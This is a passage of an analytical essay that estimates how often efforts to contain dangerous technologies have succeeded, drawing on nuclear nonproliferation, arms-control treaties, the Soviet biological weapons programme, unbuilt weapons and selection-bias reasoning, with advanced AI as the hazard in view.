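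The CIA already expected little spread five years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed, so the timing doesn't fit very well with crediting the treaty for containment. The treaty was also weak in its early years. Robichaud, in Asterisk, compares it to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". Argentina and Brazil refused to join for decades but never built a bomb. Iraq did join, and ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors missed until after the 1991 Gulf War.

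Every state that has acquired a nuclear weapon since 1970 was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it first tested or built one. This is weak evidence that the treaty worked, because we would expect much the same if it had no effect and the states that wanted bombs stayed out or left.

India and Japan offer better evidence about promises of protection. McNamara thought neither country would have much desire for the bomb unless China got one. Ten years after China did, India, which had no nuclear-armed ally, exploded a device, while Japan, which had American protection, did not build one. Protection may not explain the difference, because the CIA already thought the Japanese had unusually strong inhibitions about nuclear weapons. France also built a bomb despite having American protection, and Sweden and Switzerland had neither protection nor a bomb.

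Pakistan and Egypt are the most useful pair for judging controls on supply. In 1966 American intelligence judged that these two and South Africa were the countries most likely to want nuclear weapons in the next decade, and that none of them could succeed without substantial outside help. According to Lavoy, Egypt asked the Soviet Union and China for weapons, both refused, and it gave up after losing the 1967 war with Israel. Pakistan got foreign help and built a bomb. South Africa, however, built six weapons largely on its own. So refusing to help can stop a state with weak industry, but it won't reliably stop one with engineers and uranium.

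Sanctions are hard to judge because the known cases are mostly ones where the threat of sanctions had already failed. A government that quietly gives up the idea of a bomb after a call from an American ambassador is never sanctioned. The clearest successes are probably South Korea and Taiwan, which both ended weapons programmes under American pressure. A review at H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for historians and political scientists, describes research by Coe and Vaynman showing that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to stop others from getting the bomb, partly to share the burden of enforcement.

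The evidence that military force works is weaker. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq was running a secret programme ten years later. Israel also bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria has not acquired a bomb. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites, possibly together with the Soviet Union, which rejected the idea. The Americans decided that a Chinese bomb was not dangerous enough to justify the risks.

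Sweden is the best evidence that a norm, or at least domestic opposition, can hold a country back. It had the skills to build a bomb and belonged to no alliance. According to the National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005), the Swedish military was strongly interested and ran covert weapons research in the 1950s and 1960s, while public opposition grew. In 1963 the CIA noted that the Swedish government had several times seemed about to decide and then put it off. The CIA thought the decision would depend largely on how many other countries got the bomb. If that was right, restraint elsewhere made restraint easier in Sweden, and each success made the next one a little more likely.

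Most countries, though, lack nuclear weapons mainly because they have had little interest in them. As far as anyone knows, about 160 of today's states have never explored a weapons programme. A 1985 American intelligence memorandum, which Lavoy quotes, said the spread was slow mainly because developing countries had weaker incentives to build the bomb than analysts once thought. It added that almost all the changes over the previous decade had raised the costs of a bomb or reduced the expected gains.

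I think the effort to control the spread of nuclear weapons made a real difference in a modest number of countries, perhaps five to fifteen. This is a rough judgement based mostly on the 21 states that explored or launched programmes and stopped. It is still a major achievement, because a few more nuclear states in the Middle East or East Asia could have mattered a great deal, but it doesn't mean that policy kept a large number of countries from getting nuclear weapons.

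### Failures that fed each other, and a few reversals

India made its first bomb, tested in 1974, using facilities that other countries had helped it build for peaceful purposes. The CIA had already pointed out in 1963 that a reactor India had built with Canada could produce enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year, and that India could be free of foreign controls on it in about two years. Suppliers tightened their export rules only after the test.

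Pakistan developed nuclear weapons after India did, possibly with China's help. The National Security Archive's *China May Have Helped Pakistan Nuclear Weapons Design, Newly Declassified Intelligence Indicates* (2013) describes CIA records suggesting that China gave Pakistan information on weapon design early in Pakistan's secret programme. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in that programme, then built an illicit network that sold nuclear technology abroad. When Libya gave up its programme, American and British intelligence found Chinese-language material among the weapon designs that Pakistan had supplied, according to the National Security Archive (2004). A design had apparently passed from China to Pakistan to Libya, with each failure of control making the next one easier.

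North Korea is in some ways the worst failure, because it secretly extracted plutonium while it was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. It has not disarmed despite United Nations sanctions.

Some states have given up nuclear weapons or stopped trying to build them. South Africa ended its programme in 1989 and dismantled its six weapons, and it remains the only country to have built nuclear weapons and given them all up. Libya abandoned its programme in 2003 before it had a bomb. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine handed over the Soviet weapons on their territory in return for economic and security assistance.

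These reversals show that getting the bomb, or getting close to it, need not be permanent. Later events may have made such reversals harder to repeat. Libya's government fell in 2011 after a NATO bombing campaign, and Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022. A government deciding whether to disarm today could easily conclude that nuclear weapons would have prevented these attacks, though they might not have.

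### The record at the end of 2026

The NPT's 191 members hold a conference every few years to review how it is working. In May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row, after 2015 and 2022. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that a major obstacle was a line stating that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the line. Iran rejected it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites that were under IAEA safeguards.

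A failed review conference is weaker evidence that the treaty is collapsing than it sounds. The treaty's legal obligations continue without a final document, and no new state acquired the bomb between the failures of 2015 and 2026. Nor does agreement reliably show that the treaty is working. The 1985 conference reached consensus while South Africa was building its bombs. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to reach that consensus.

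I find the damage to the treaty's basic bargain more worrying. Most members agreed to forgo nuclear weapons partly in exchange for a promise that the nuclear states would disarm. In 2026 those states removed language from the draft that would have committed them to start negotiations. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, points out that the American and Russian arsenals now have no agreed limits, for the first time since 1972.

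The wars on Iran have also made inspections harder. The United States and Israel attacked Iran in June 2025 and began a second war on 28 February 2026. At the close of the May conference, the American representative said that Iran was refusing the IAEA access and information and had enriched uranium to levels with no civilian use (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026). Without visiting a site, inspectors can't confirm what happened to the material there.

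Other governments might conclude from this war that moving towards a bomb invites attack, or that inspected sites are easy targets and only a finished bomb gives protection. We don't yet know which conclusion will prevail, and it may take a decade or more to find out, since weapons programmes are slow and secret.

Analysts are also discussing more openly which states might seek nuclear weapons next. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) examined South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Turkey as potential proliferators. Such talk is only weak evidence that a state will act. An article in War on the Rocks argues that most allies that raise the possibility of building a bomb never do, and are hoping for a firmer American commitment. South Korea also faces practical obstacles. It has no plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing used fuel, and a 2015 agreement with the United States makes it hard to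 build them, according to the PIR Center's *Nuclear Newcomers Club*.

Many states could build a bomb but show no sign of wanting one. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, lists Argentina, Brazil, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as non-nuclear states that enrich uranium today and do not intend to make weapons.

We can say only that these states have shown restraint so far. Unlike smallpox, the hazard can return by itself, because a state that declines to build a bomb this year can change its mind next year, and building one will probably be easier than it was in 1963. Statisticians call such observations censored, meaning that the counting stopped before the outcome was known. If a light bulb is still burning after 1,000 hours, for example, we know that it lasts at least that long, but not when it will fail.

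We can still judge the effort over a stated period. Six states got the bomb in the 25 years before the treaty came into force. Three more (India, South Africa and Pakistan) got it in the next 25 years, and only North Korea has done so since. The spread has slowed a great deal, and no other state has got the bomb in the 20 years since North Korea's first test. Nonproliferation therefore belongs with the campaigns against polio and Guinea worm among the unfinished containment attempts, with a good record up to December 2026 and no end date.

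## Finding the success rate of treaties and weapons bans

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is one of many agreements to keep states from building, holding or using a weapon. A large group of such attempts should give a better base rate than any one treaty. Two broad surveys from 2022 seem to contradict each other. One lists 44 attempts at arms control and rates most of them at least partly successful. The other pools the research on international treaties of every kind and finds that they have mostly failed to produce their intended effects.

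### Forty-four attempts at arms control

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) lists attempts to control weapons, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which are bombs that scatter smaller bomblets. It counts an attempt as successful if it restrained how states developed, mass-produced, deployed or used a weapon. An attempt can count without a treaty. For example, the list includes Germany's withdrawal of a saw-backed bayonet in the First World War, after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers found with one.

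Scharre and Lamberth describe each outcome in a few words instead of using a fixed scale. Their descriptions sort fairly easily into six groups:

| Outcome | Attempts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 16 | Blinding lasers, weapons in Antarctica |
| Mostly successful, with exceptions | 8 | Nuclear tests, chemical weapons, landmines |
| Mixed or partial | 5 | Incendiary weapons, missile exports |
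| Worked for a time, then lapsed | 6 | Size of navies between the world wars, missile defences |
| Failed | 6 | Crossbows, bombing of undefended cities |
| Unknown | 3 | Poisoned arrows in ancient India |

Of the 41 attempts with known outcomes, 24 (59 percent) succeeded fully or mostly. The rate falls to 39 percent if only the 16 full successes count. It rises to 71 percent if the mixed cases also count as successes, and to 85 percent if the lapsed ones do too.

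These rates also depend on what counts as one attempt. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 fills two rows, one for weapons of mass destruction in space and one for weapons on the moon, and both are successes. Five successive agreements between Washington and Moscow on the size of their nuclear arsenals share one row. Other lists are much longer. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, and *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) uses an Uppsala University database of 128. The 44 rows are a selection, and we can't assume that the agreements left out did equally well.

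Some of the ratings are also more favorable than the accompanying discussion. Scharre and Lamberth write that the landmine and cluster munition treaties have a mixed record of restraining states, and that the United States, Russia and China never signed the landmine ban. Yet they rate both treaties "generally successful, with some exceptions" in the table.

### What 224 studies of treaties found

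Steven Hoffman, a Canadian scholar of global health law, led the other survey, which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. His team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects in numbers, according to his account for Democracy Without Borders. The team then used a meta-analysis to pool the results of the 82 better studies into overall estimates. The analysis included only treaties among more than two countries.

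The studies measured outcomes as different as trade, torture and child labour, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic to compare them. A Z-statistic is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. If a study finds that a treaty cut pollution by 6 percent, with a standard error of 3 percentage points, Z is 2. Researchers usually treat a Z above about 2 or below about -2 as unlikely to be due to chance.

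A Z-statistic depends on both the size of an effect and the certainty of the estimate. If another study finds a cut of 2 percent with a standard error of half a percentage point, Z is 4, even though that treaty had only a third of the effect. The method is therefore better at showing whether treaties have any effect than how large it is.

Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance had a measurable effect in the intended direction. The team found no measurable effect overall for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security. Mathieu Poirier, who co-wrote the study, answered "Not really" to the title question of Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

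That answer slightly overstates the evidence. Poirier and Hoffman themselves write that many treaties outside trade and finance either have not worked or have not been studied rigorously enough to show that they do. Similarly, if a school tests a new reading programme on twelve pupils and finds no clear improvement, the programme may be useless, or twelve pupils may be too few to tell.

The study's main practical advice is that treaties should include enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Outside trade and finance, this was the only design feature that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency did not. But the evidence for enforcement is weak. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that two of the five environmental treaties had enforcement mechanisms, and none of the 28 treaties on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and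 security did. The finding therefore depends on two environmental treaties out of 33, and we can't infer from it how an enforced security treaty would perform.

The team planned to compare treaties by policy field and by enforcement before seeing the results, as its published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, shows. However, the project began as a study of health, and the protocol's examples of policy fields did not include security.

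### Which states choose to sign

The most serious objection to studies of this kind, which is much older than Hoffman's review, is that states choose which treaties to join, so members and non-members differ before the treaty has any effect. Similarly, people in a running club run more than their neighbours, but many of them were runners before they joined.

In a 2005 debate among political scientists, Jana von Stein warned that treaties may mainly screen states, by attracting the ones that would have behaved well anyway. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) accepted that selection was a real problem but replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time, so evidence of screening doesn't show that the treaty had no effect. The paper also disputed von Stein's statistical method and argued that selection bias explained little of the difference between the two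 sides' estimates.

Selection could distort the results in Hoffman's review in either direction. Trade agreements may look effective partly because governments join them when they already plan to open their markets. Human rights treaties may look useless or harmful because some repressive governments sign them for diplomatic credit. Poirier and Hoffman suggest this may explain their strangest result, that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with an increase in child labour. That convention is especially hard to study because every UN member except the United States has ratified it, which leaves almost no outsiders for comparison.

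Results for the UN treaty against torture also conflict. One study found that states were less likely to torture a year after signing, while another found that signing made torture more likely. Across treaties, Hoffman's team found larger effects when studies measured them at signing than at ratification or when the treaty came into force. The team suggests this is because the negotiations themselves change how governments behave. Another possible reason is that governments sign when they are already changing their behavior.

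Ratification is a poor measure of how states behave. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that 27 percent of the states in the Outer Space Treaty had signed without ratifying, yet nobody is known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit. They also found no significant link between a treaty's design and the share of signatories that did not ratify it. They suspect that domestic politics matters more, though they can't show this with their data.

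### How both surveys can be right

Scharre and Lamberth's table records what states did, while Hoffman's team pooled studies that estimate how much a treaty changed states' behavior. If states would have held back without an agreement, it can count as a success by the table's standard but have no effect by the studies' standard.

Scharre and Lamberth have no comparison group, so their table can't show which agreements changed what states did and which recorded what states already preferred. Putting weapons on the moon, for example, would have been extremely expensive and of little use. They do compare the outcome of the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the 25 to 30 nuclear states that many people once expected, but in 1963 American intelligence expected far fewer.

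*Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025) examines 29 agreements since 1918 between rival states in Europe on conventional weapons, meaning those that are not nuclear, chemical or biological. Only seven changed the existing military balance or battle lines, which gives some idea of how often agreements demand a real sacrifice. The other 22 usually left strong and weak states as they were. Such agreements can still save money and lives by freezing an arms race, but compliance with them is less impressive because states find it easier to keep a promise that leaves their position unchanged.

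The surveys also cover different agreements. Hoffman's team left out treaties between only two countries, which rules out most of the famous deals between Washington and Moscow. Scharre and Lamberth left out human rights, trade and the environment. Scharre and Lamberth's table covers the more relevant cases for judging attempts to contain a dangerous technology, but Hoffman's review uses the better test.

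The arms control table therefore somewhat supports the claim that people have contained hazards before, but Hoffman's review is a good reason to doubt that their efforts caused the containment.

### The arms races missing from the list

A list of agreements leaves out most of the occasions when states failed to agree. Scharre and Lamberth include one such failure, a proposed ban on submarines that never came into force, but several others belong on their list just as much. Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) describes failed attempts between the world wars to limit armies and air forces, and failed talks between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1964 on freezing nuclear arms.

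They attribute these failures to a conflict between transparency and security. A state will not accept limits unless it can check that its rival is keeping to them, but inspectors who can check this may also learn how to defeat the state they are inspecting. Britain opposed inspections between the wars partly because they would have shown how little war material it had. Limits on battleships were easier because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could do the checking. The 1964 freeze failed, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missile launchers.

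If this theory is right, existing agreements are a favourable sample, because they mostly cover weapons that rivals could monitor without revealing too much. Eradication campaigns similarly targeted diseases that planners thought they could eradicate.

Most arms races never produced a serious negotiation. Scharre and Lamberth call arms control "the exception rather than the rule", and Vaynman counts 225 agreements in three centuries, which makes it only somewhat more common than war between states. A success rate should count only attempts at containment, so it should exclude arms races that nobody tried to stop. Those races still matter for forecasting what will happen with a new weapon. If states made a serious attempt to control one dangerous weapon in three, and half of those attempts succeeded, they would control only one in six.

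### Successes that have lapsed since 2022

Scharre and Lamberth rated the limits on American and Russian nuclear arsenals a success in October 2022. New START, the last treaty that set such limits, expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* reports that Russia offered to observe the main limits for one more year, but that the United States had not done the same. These limits now belong with the lapsed agreements.

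This leaves 15 full successes and seven lapses. At least 30 of the attempts worked well for a time, so nearly a quarter of those have lapsed. More will probably lapse, because many of those that remain are only a few decades old.

The table lists three limits on the quantity of weapons: those on navies between the wars, conventional forces in Europe, and nuclear arsenals. All three have lapsed. The treaties on missile defences and intermediate-range missiles, which bound only Washington and Moscow, have lapsed too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that the United States withdrew from the intermediate-range treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations, and that Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by it.

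None of these treaties ended because it had achieved its purpose. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how eight major agreements, including the bans on biological and nuclear weapons, provide for their own ending. None gives criteria for closing the agreement once it has succeeded. They mainly set out how a member can leave before then.

The treaty on missile defences lasted 30 years, and the naval treaties held back the building of large warships for 14. Both count as containment successes for those periods, so NIPP (2025), an American think tank, seems to go too far when it calls the belief that such agreements can reduce the risk of war naive and "unsupported by history". But these successes are much weaker evidence that people could contain a hazard permanently.

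The landmine and cluster munition treaties are still in force but have begun to lose members. Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined either treaty and has used antipersonnel mines widely in Ukraine.

Most members of the mine ban have stayed, and by 2022 states had destroyed more than 53 million stockpiled mines. But counting members exaggerates how well the ban is holding, because a country with no threatening neighbour gives up little by staying. The countries that left have some of the strongest military reasons to want mines. "Mixed" now seems a fairer rating for both treaties than "generally successful".

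### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it at once and was one of the three governments responsible for keeping its official records, but then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme.

Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which the Soviet government presented as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, and its scientists worked on weapons to spread anthrax, plague and smallpox. The Soviet Union had also proposed the campaign to eradicate smallpox and donated large amounts of vaccine.

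In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, but some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that Russia had inherited an illegal programme.

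The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors who could have discovered violations. Anyone who rated it in 1978 would probably have called it a clear success, because nobody was using biological weapons in war and both superpowers had promised not to have any. Nuclear arms reduction treaties did have on-site inspections, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) gives those inspections much of the credit for making the treaties effective.

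Scharre and Lamberth rate the Biological Weapons Convention as generally successful, with some exceptions, but "mixed" seems the highest rating it has earned. The Soviet Union continued what was probably the largest biological weapons programme in history during the convention's first 17 years in force. The United States had renounced such weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, so the convention did little to restrain either superpower in that period. It may have discouraged smaller states, and no country is known to have used biological weapons in a major war since.

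Iraq also had a secret biological weapons programme, and it hid most of it for years after the 1991 Gulf War. Coe and Vaynman recount that outsiders discovered the hidden parts only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. In both countries, outsiders learned the truth largely because somebody happened to leave. If such programmes have an even chance of ever being discovered, we should expect roughly one undiscovered programme for each one we know about.

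A state that has actually stopped can also look like a violator. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but American intelligence still believed in 2002 that they were continuing, mostly because Iraq had hidden them so well before. Hidden violations are probably the bigger problem for a table of successes, though, because people tend to assume that a treaty is working until they find evidence that it isn't.

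The problem doesn't affect every row equally. Of the 16 attempts that Scharre and Lamberth rate as full successes, 12 concern using or deploying a weapon, which other states can often see. For example, it is hard to hide that a laser has blinded a soldier. Bans on research and production are much easier to violate secretly, because the work can happen in an ordinary-looking laboratory.

Each of these corrections lowers the success rate a little:

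| Version of the table | Successes | Attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharre and Lamberth's ratings from 2022 | 24 | 41 | 59% |
| With nuclear arsenal limits counted as lapsed | 23 | 41 | 56% |
| With landmines, cluster munitions and biological weapons also rated mixed | 20 | 41 | 49% |
| With the three failed negotiations also added | 20 | 44 | 45% |

Roughly half is therefore a reasonable estimate of the success rate for arms control attempts that reached serious negotiation. It is probably still too high, since three added failures can't represent all the talks that collapsed. It also counts as a success every case in which states would have held back without any agreement.

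## Correcting for which cases get remembered

Every count so far includes only attempts that left a record someone later looked up. In the arms control table, roughly half of the attempts succeeded. That rate is too high if historians have forgotten many of the failures, and too low if governments have quietly dropped dangerous weapons that nobody thought to list. Both kinds of omission exist, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

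### Which outcomes people notice

People remember the smallpox campaign partly because it ended with a public declaration of victory. Nobody held a ceremony when the hookworm campaign wound down in the 1920s. Someone who learns about eradication from anniversaries and speeches will hear about smallpox many times but may never hear about the campaign against yaws.

Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people remember dangerous new weapons and failures of arms control much better than weapons that were proposed but never built. He concludes that people underestimate how often states and companies have held back from a technology.

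Both biases probably arise because people notice outcomes that change something. Eradicating a disease is a visible change, as is the appearance of a new weapon when arms control fails. Little changes when an eradication campaign fails or when arms control stops a weapon before armies have it. We should therefore expect people to remember successes more readily when the hazard is old and failures more readily when it is new. Secret treaty violations are an exception, because these failures are hidden.

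Advanced AI is a new hazard, so the bias Maas describes matters to anyone comparing AI with past technologies. But writers also choose cases to suit their arguments, and can even use the same case for opposite purposes. Suleyman counts the flying shuttle and Tokugawa Japan among the failures of resistance to technology because he looks at the eventual outcome. Both are also on Maas's list of technologies that people delayed or did without, because Maas looks at the long delay before that outcome.

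We can classify the Japanese case by stating a period. If the Tokugawa government held back firearms for 250 years, as Maas reports, containment succeeded for that long. Maas also points out that weavers had worked for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, but nobody was trying to stop it during that time, so the delay doesn't count as a containment attempt.

### Technologies that nobody built

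Maas has many more examples. The physicist Edward Teller planned a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on "death dust", radioactive material meant to poison an area. The Soviet Union also abandoned OGAS, an early version of the internet. Maas's working list has about 160 candidates, though he acknowledges that many still need much more research. He suspects that even a long list is an undercount, because governments may have dropped other projects without leaving a public record.

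A technology can stay unbuilt for many reasons, and only some of them count as containment. A government that drops a weapon because it doesn't work has not contained a hazard. Maas concedes much of this. In some of his cases, officials thought the technology was unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and in others infighting or political instability stopped it. He sees genuine concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only "a few cases".

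Fourteen of his examples sort roughly like this:

| Technology | Why it stalled | Deliberate containment? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, in states that considered them and stopped | Outside pressure, allies' protection, domestic opposition, little interest | Yes, in some states |
| Weather warfare | Public exposure, then a treaty | Yes |
| Guns in Tokugawa Japan | Government policy | Yes, for a stated period |
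| Nuclear-powered cruise missile | Better alternatives, radiation risk | Partly |
| Space-based missile defences | Cost, technical problems, treaty commitments | Partly |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | Cost, risk of accidents | Partly |
| Copper needles in orbit to relay radio signals | Better alternatives, protests by astronomers | Partly |
| 10-gigaton bomb | No clear military use | Doubtful |
| "Death dust" | Better alternatives | Doubtful |
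| Soviet computer network | Rivalry between ministries | No |
| French hovertrain | Conflicts of interest among officials | No |
| Electric cars in the early 1900s | Short range, unmanly image | No |
| Mechanised sawmills in England | Mistaken belief that Parliament had banned them | No |
| Flying shuttle before 1733 | Nobody thought of it | No |

Only three of the fourteen are fairly clear cases of containment. Four are mixed, and the remaining seven are doubtful or have nothing to do with containment.

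The nuclear-powered missile shows why the mixed cases are hard to classify. Its engine ran successfully on a test stand in Nevada in 1964. The missile would have spread radiation along its route, possibly over allied countries, and nobody had a safe way to test it in flight. But ballistic missiles were faster and harder to shoot down, so the Pentagon had good reason to cancel the project even if its officials didn't care about the radiation.

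Even the clear cases are more complicated than they sound. The United States stopped seeding clouds over North Vietnamese supply routes in 1972, after newspapers had exposed the operation. Governments did not sign the treaty banning hostile weather modification until 1977, although Maas writes that treaties ended the weather control programmes of the Vietnam era. The treaty may have stopped anyone from starting again.

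In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) argue that major powers have never clearly held back from developing a powerful military technology unless something else could readily take its place. Most of the weapons on Maas's list fit that claim. For example, a country with hydrogen bombs gave up very little by not building a much bigger bomb. A state that gives up little may still be restraining itself deliberately, but its restraint is weaker evidence that it would give up something it badly wanted.

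The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, collects cases in which someone could expect substantial value from a technology but passed it up because of harms that would fall on others. This excludes weapons that officials dropped because they were useless or purely out of fear for themselves. *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws on three case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, on nuclear power, geoengineering (here, putting particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight) and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

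AI Impacts puts the value of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. It estimates that forgoing challenge trials during the COVID-19 pandemic cost a similar amount in total and led to 100,000 to a million deaths. It also lists many more plausible cases that it has not investigated than ones it has. Excalibur, a proposed X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, is on that list and among Maas's examples of restraint. It may not belong on either, since the laser never worked well enough to be a real temptation.

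Heninger's three cases are good evidence that people can hold back a valuable technology for decades, but much weaker evidence that they hold back the right ones. Restraint counts as a containment success only if the technology was a real hazard, and restrictions on nuclear power and challenge trials may have caused more deaths than they prevented. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar complaint in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to their book, which argues for halting the development of superhuman AI. They think regulators essentially destroyed the American nuclear power industry, and that the US drug regulator kills far more people through delay than it saves. They also take this as proof that humanity can impede technology when it tries. It does prove that, but a society that restrains technologies more or less at random will sometimes restrain a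 dangerous one by luck.

Work on unbuilt technologies can also resume. Russia announced a nuclear-powered cruise missile in 2018 and has tested it since, and the United States began planning space-based missile interceptors again in 2025. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread, because once a technology exists, others can copy the designs and see the benefits. If so, technologies that nobody built were easier to contain, and their success rate would overstate the chance of containing one that already exists.

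A more basic problem with using Maas's list to estimate a success rate is that he collected cases of restraint, so the list can add successes to the count but almost no failures. Suppose ten of his 160 candidates turned out to be deliberate containment of a dangerous weapon, and the arms control table had missed all ten. The corrected table had 20 successes in 44 attempts, or 45 percent. Adding these ten would make it 30 in 54, or 56 percent.

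Maas is right that we undercount restraint, but we probably also undercount the objections that governments overruled. In October 1949, the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb, and three months later President Truman ordered the work to continue. If an equally thorough search for failures found ten like this one, the rate would be 30 in 64, or 47 percent, which is almost the same as the original rate.

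His largest group of successes, the nuclear programmes that states abandoned, adds no new cases, because Bleek's count of 31 states that explored nuclear weapons already includes them.

### Three successes out of fifty

How someone found a case can matter more than the case itself. Suppose people have tried 50 times to contain some kind of hazard. Every attempt had the same chance of success, either 10 percent or 70 percent, and we start out thinking the two are equally likely.

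Someone now draws three of the 50 attempts at random and finds that all three succeeded. The chance of that is 0.7³ = 0.343 at the higher rate and 0.1³ = 0.001 at the lower one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 343 to 1 in favour of the higher rate, and we should become about 99.7 percent confident in it.

Now suppose that an optimist instead searches through all 50 attempts and names three successes. That only requires there to be at least three successes somewhere among the 50. At the higher rate this is practically certain, since we would expect 35. At the lower rate we would expect five, and the chance of getting fewer than three is small:

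- The chance of no successes is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent.
- The chance of exactly one is about 2.9 percent.
- The chance of exactly two is about 7.8 percent.

These add up to about 11 percent, so at the lower rate the optimist would still find three successes about 89 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.89, or about 1.13, so our confidence in the higher rate should rise from 50 percent to about 53 percent. The three cases could be the same ones as in the random draw, and just as well documented.

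How we learn of real examples usually falls between these extremes. Suppose any given success is ten times as likely to come to mind as any given failure. The first case that comes to mind will then be a success about 96 percent of the time at the higher rate and 53 percent at the lower one. Three successes in a row favour the higher rate by only about 6 to 1.

If failures come to mind more easily, as Maas suspects they do with weapons, the correction goes the other way. Three successes that come to mind despite such a bias are even better evidence than three random ones:

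| How the three successes came up | Likelihood ratio for the higher rate | Confidence in the higher rate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Someone searched all 50 for successes | 1.13 | 53% |
| Successes come to mind ten times as easily | About 6 | 86% |
| Random draw | 343 | 99.7% |
| Failures come to mind ten times as easily | About 5,100 | 99.98% |

Nobody knows the size of the bias for any of the cases in this debate, so the figures in the second and fourth rows are only illustrations. But they show why resolving a dispute about the history of smallpox or nuclear weapons often can't settle the larger argument. Two people can agree on every fact about three successes and still disagree about the success rate, because they disagree about how those three came to be the ones discussed.

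A pessimist who searches for failures has the same problem. Even if 70 percent of attempts succeed, we should expect 15 failures among the 50, so anyone who looks will almost certainly find three. Naming the printing press, the crossbow and the flying shuttle as failures therefore doesn't favour either rate.

A longer list of successes is stronger evidence for the higher rate. At the lower rate, there is only about a 2.5 percent chance of ten or more successes among the 50 attempts, so a list of ten favours the higher rate by about 40 to 1. This holds only if all ten come from the same 50 attempts. An optimist can easily reach ten by adding regional campaigns, unbuilt weapons and banned chemicals, but each addition brings in a new group of attempts with its own failures.

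### Disasters that leave no witnesses

Some failures would go unrecorded because they would leave nobody alive to record them. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, a 2005 paper by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, points out that observers can only ever find that their own species has survived so far, however common such catastrophes may be. Life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years therefore does not by itself show that catastrophes capable of ending it are extremely rare.

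*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) applied the argument to asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. It claimed that people who rely on observed frequencies will systematically underestimate the risk of disasters that destroy observers. The "anthropic shadow" consists of the histories that left no survivors to look back on them.

Three years earlier, Ćirković (2007) had illustrated the argument with numbers in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of an enormous volcanic eruption in some period, and a 10 percent chance that humanity survives it. Imagine 100 planets like ours. Fifty have no eruption, and humanity survives on five of the fifty that do. People are alive on 55 planets, and only five of those, about 9 percent, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption was 50 percent,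 5.5 times as high.

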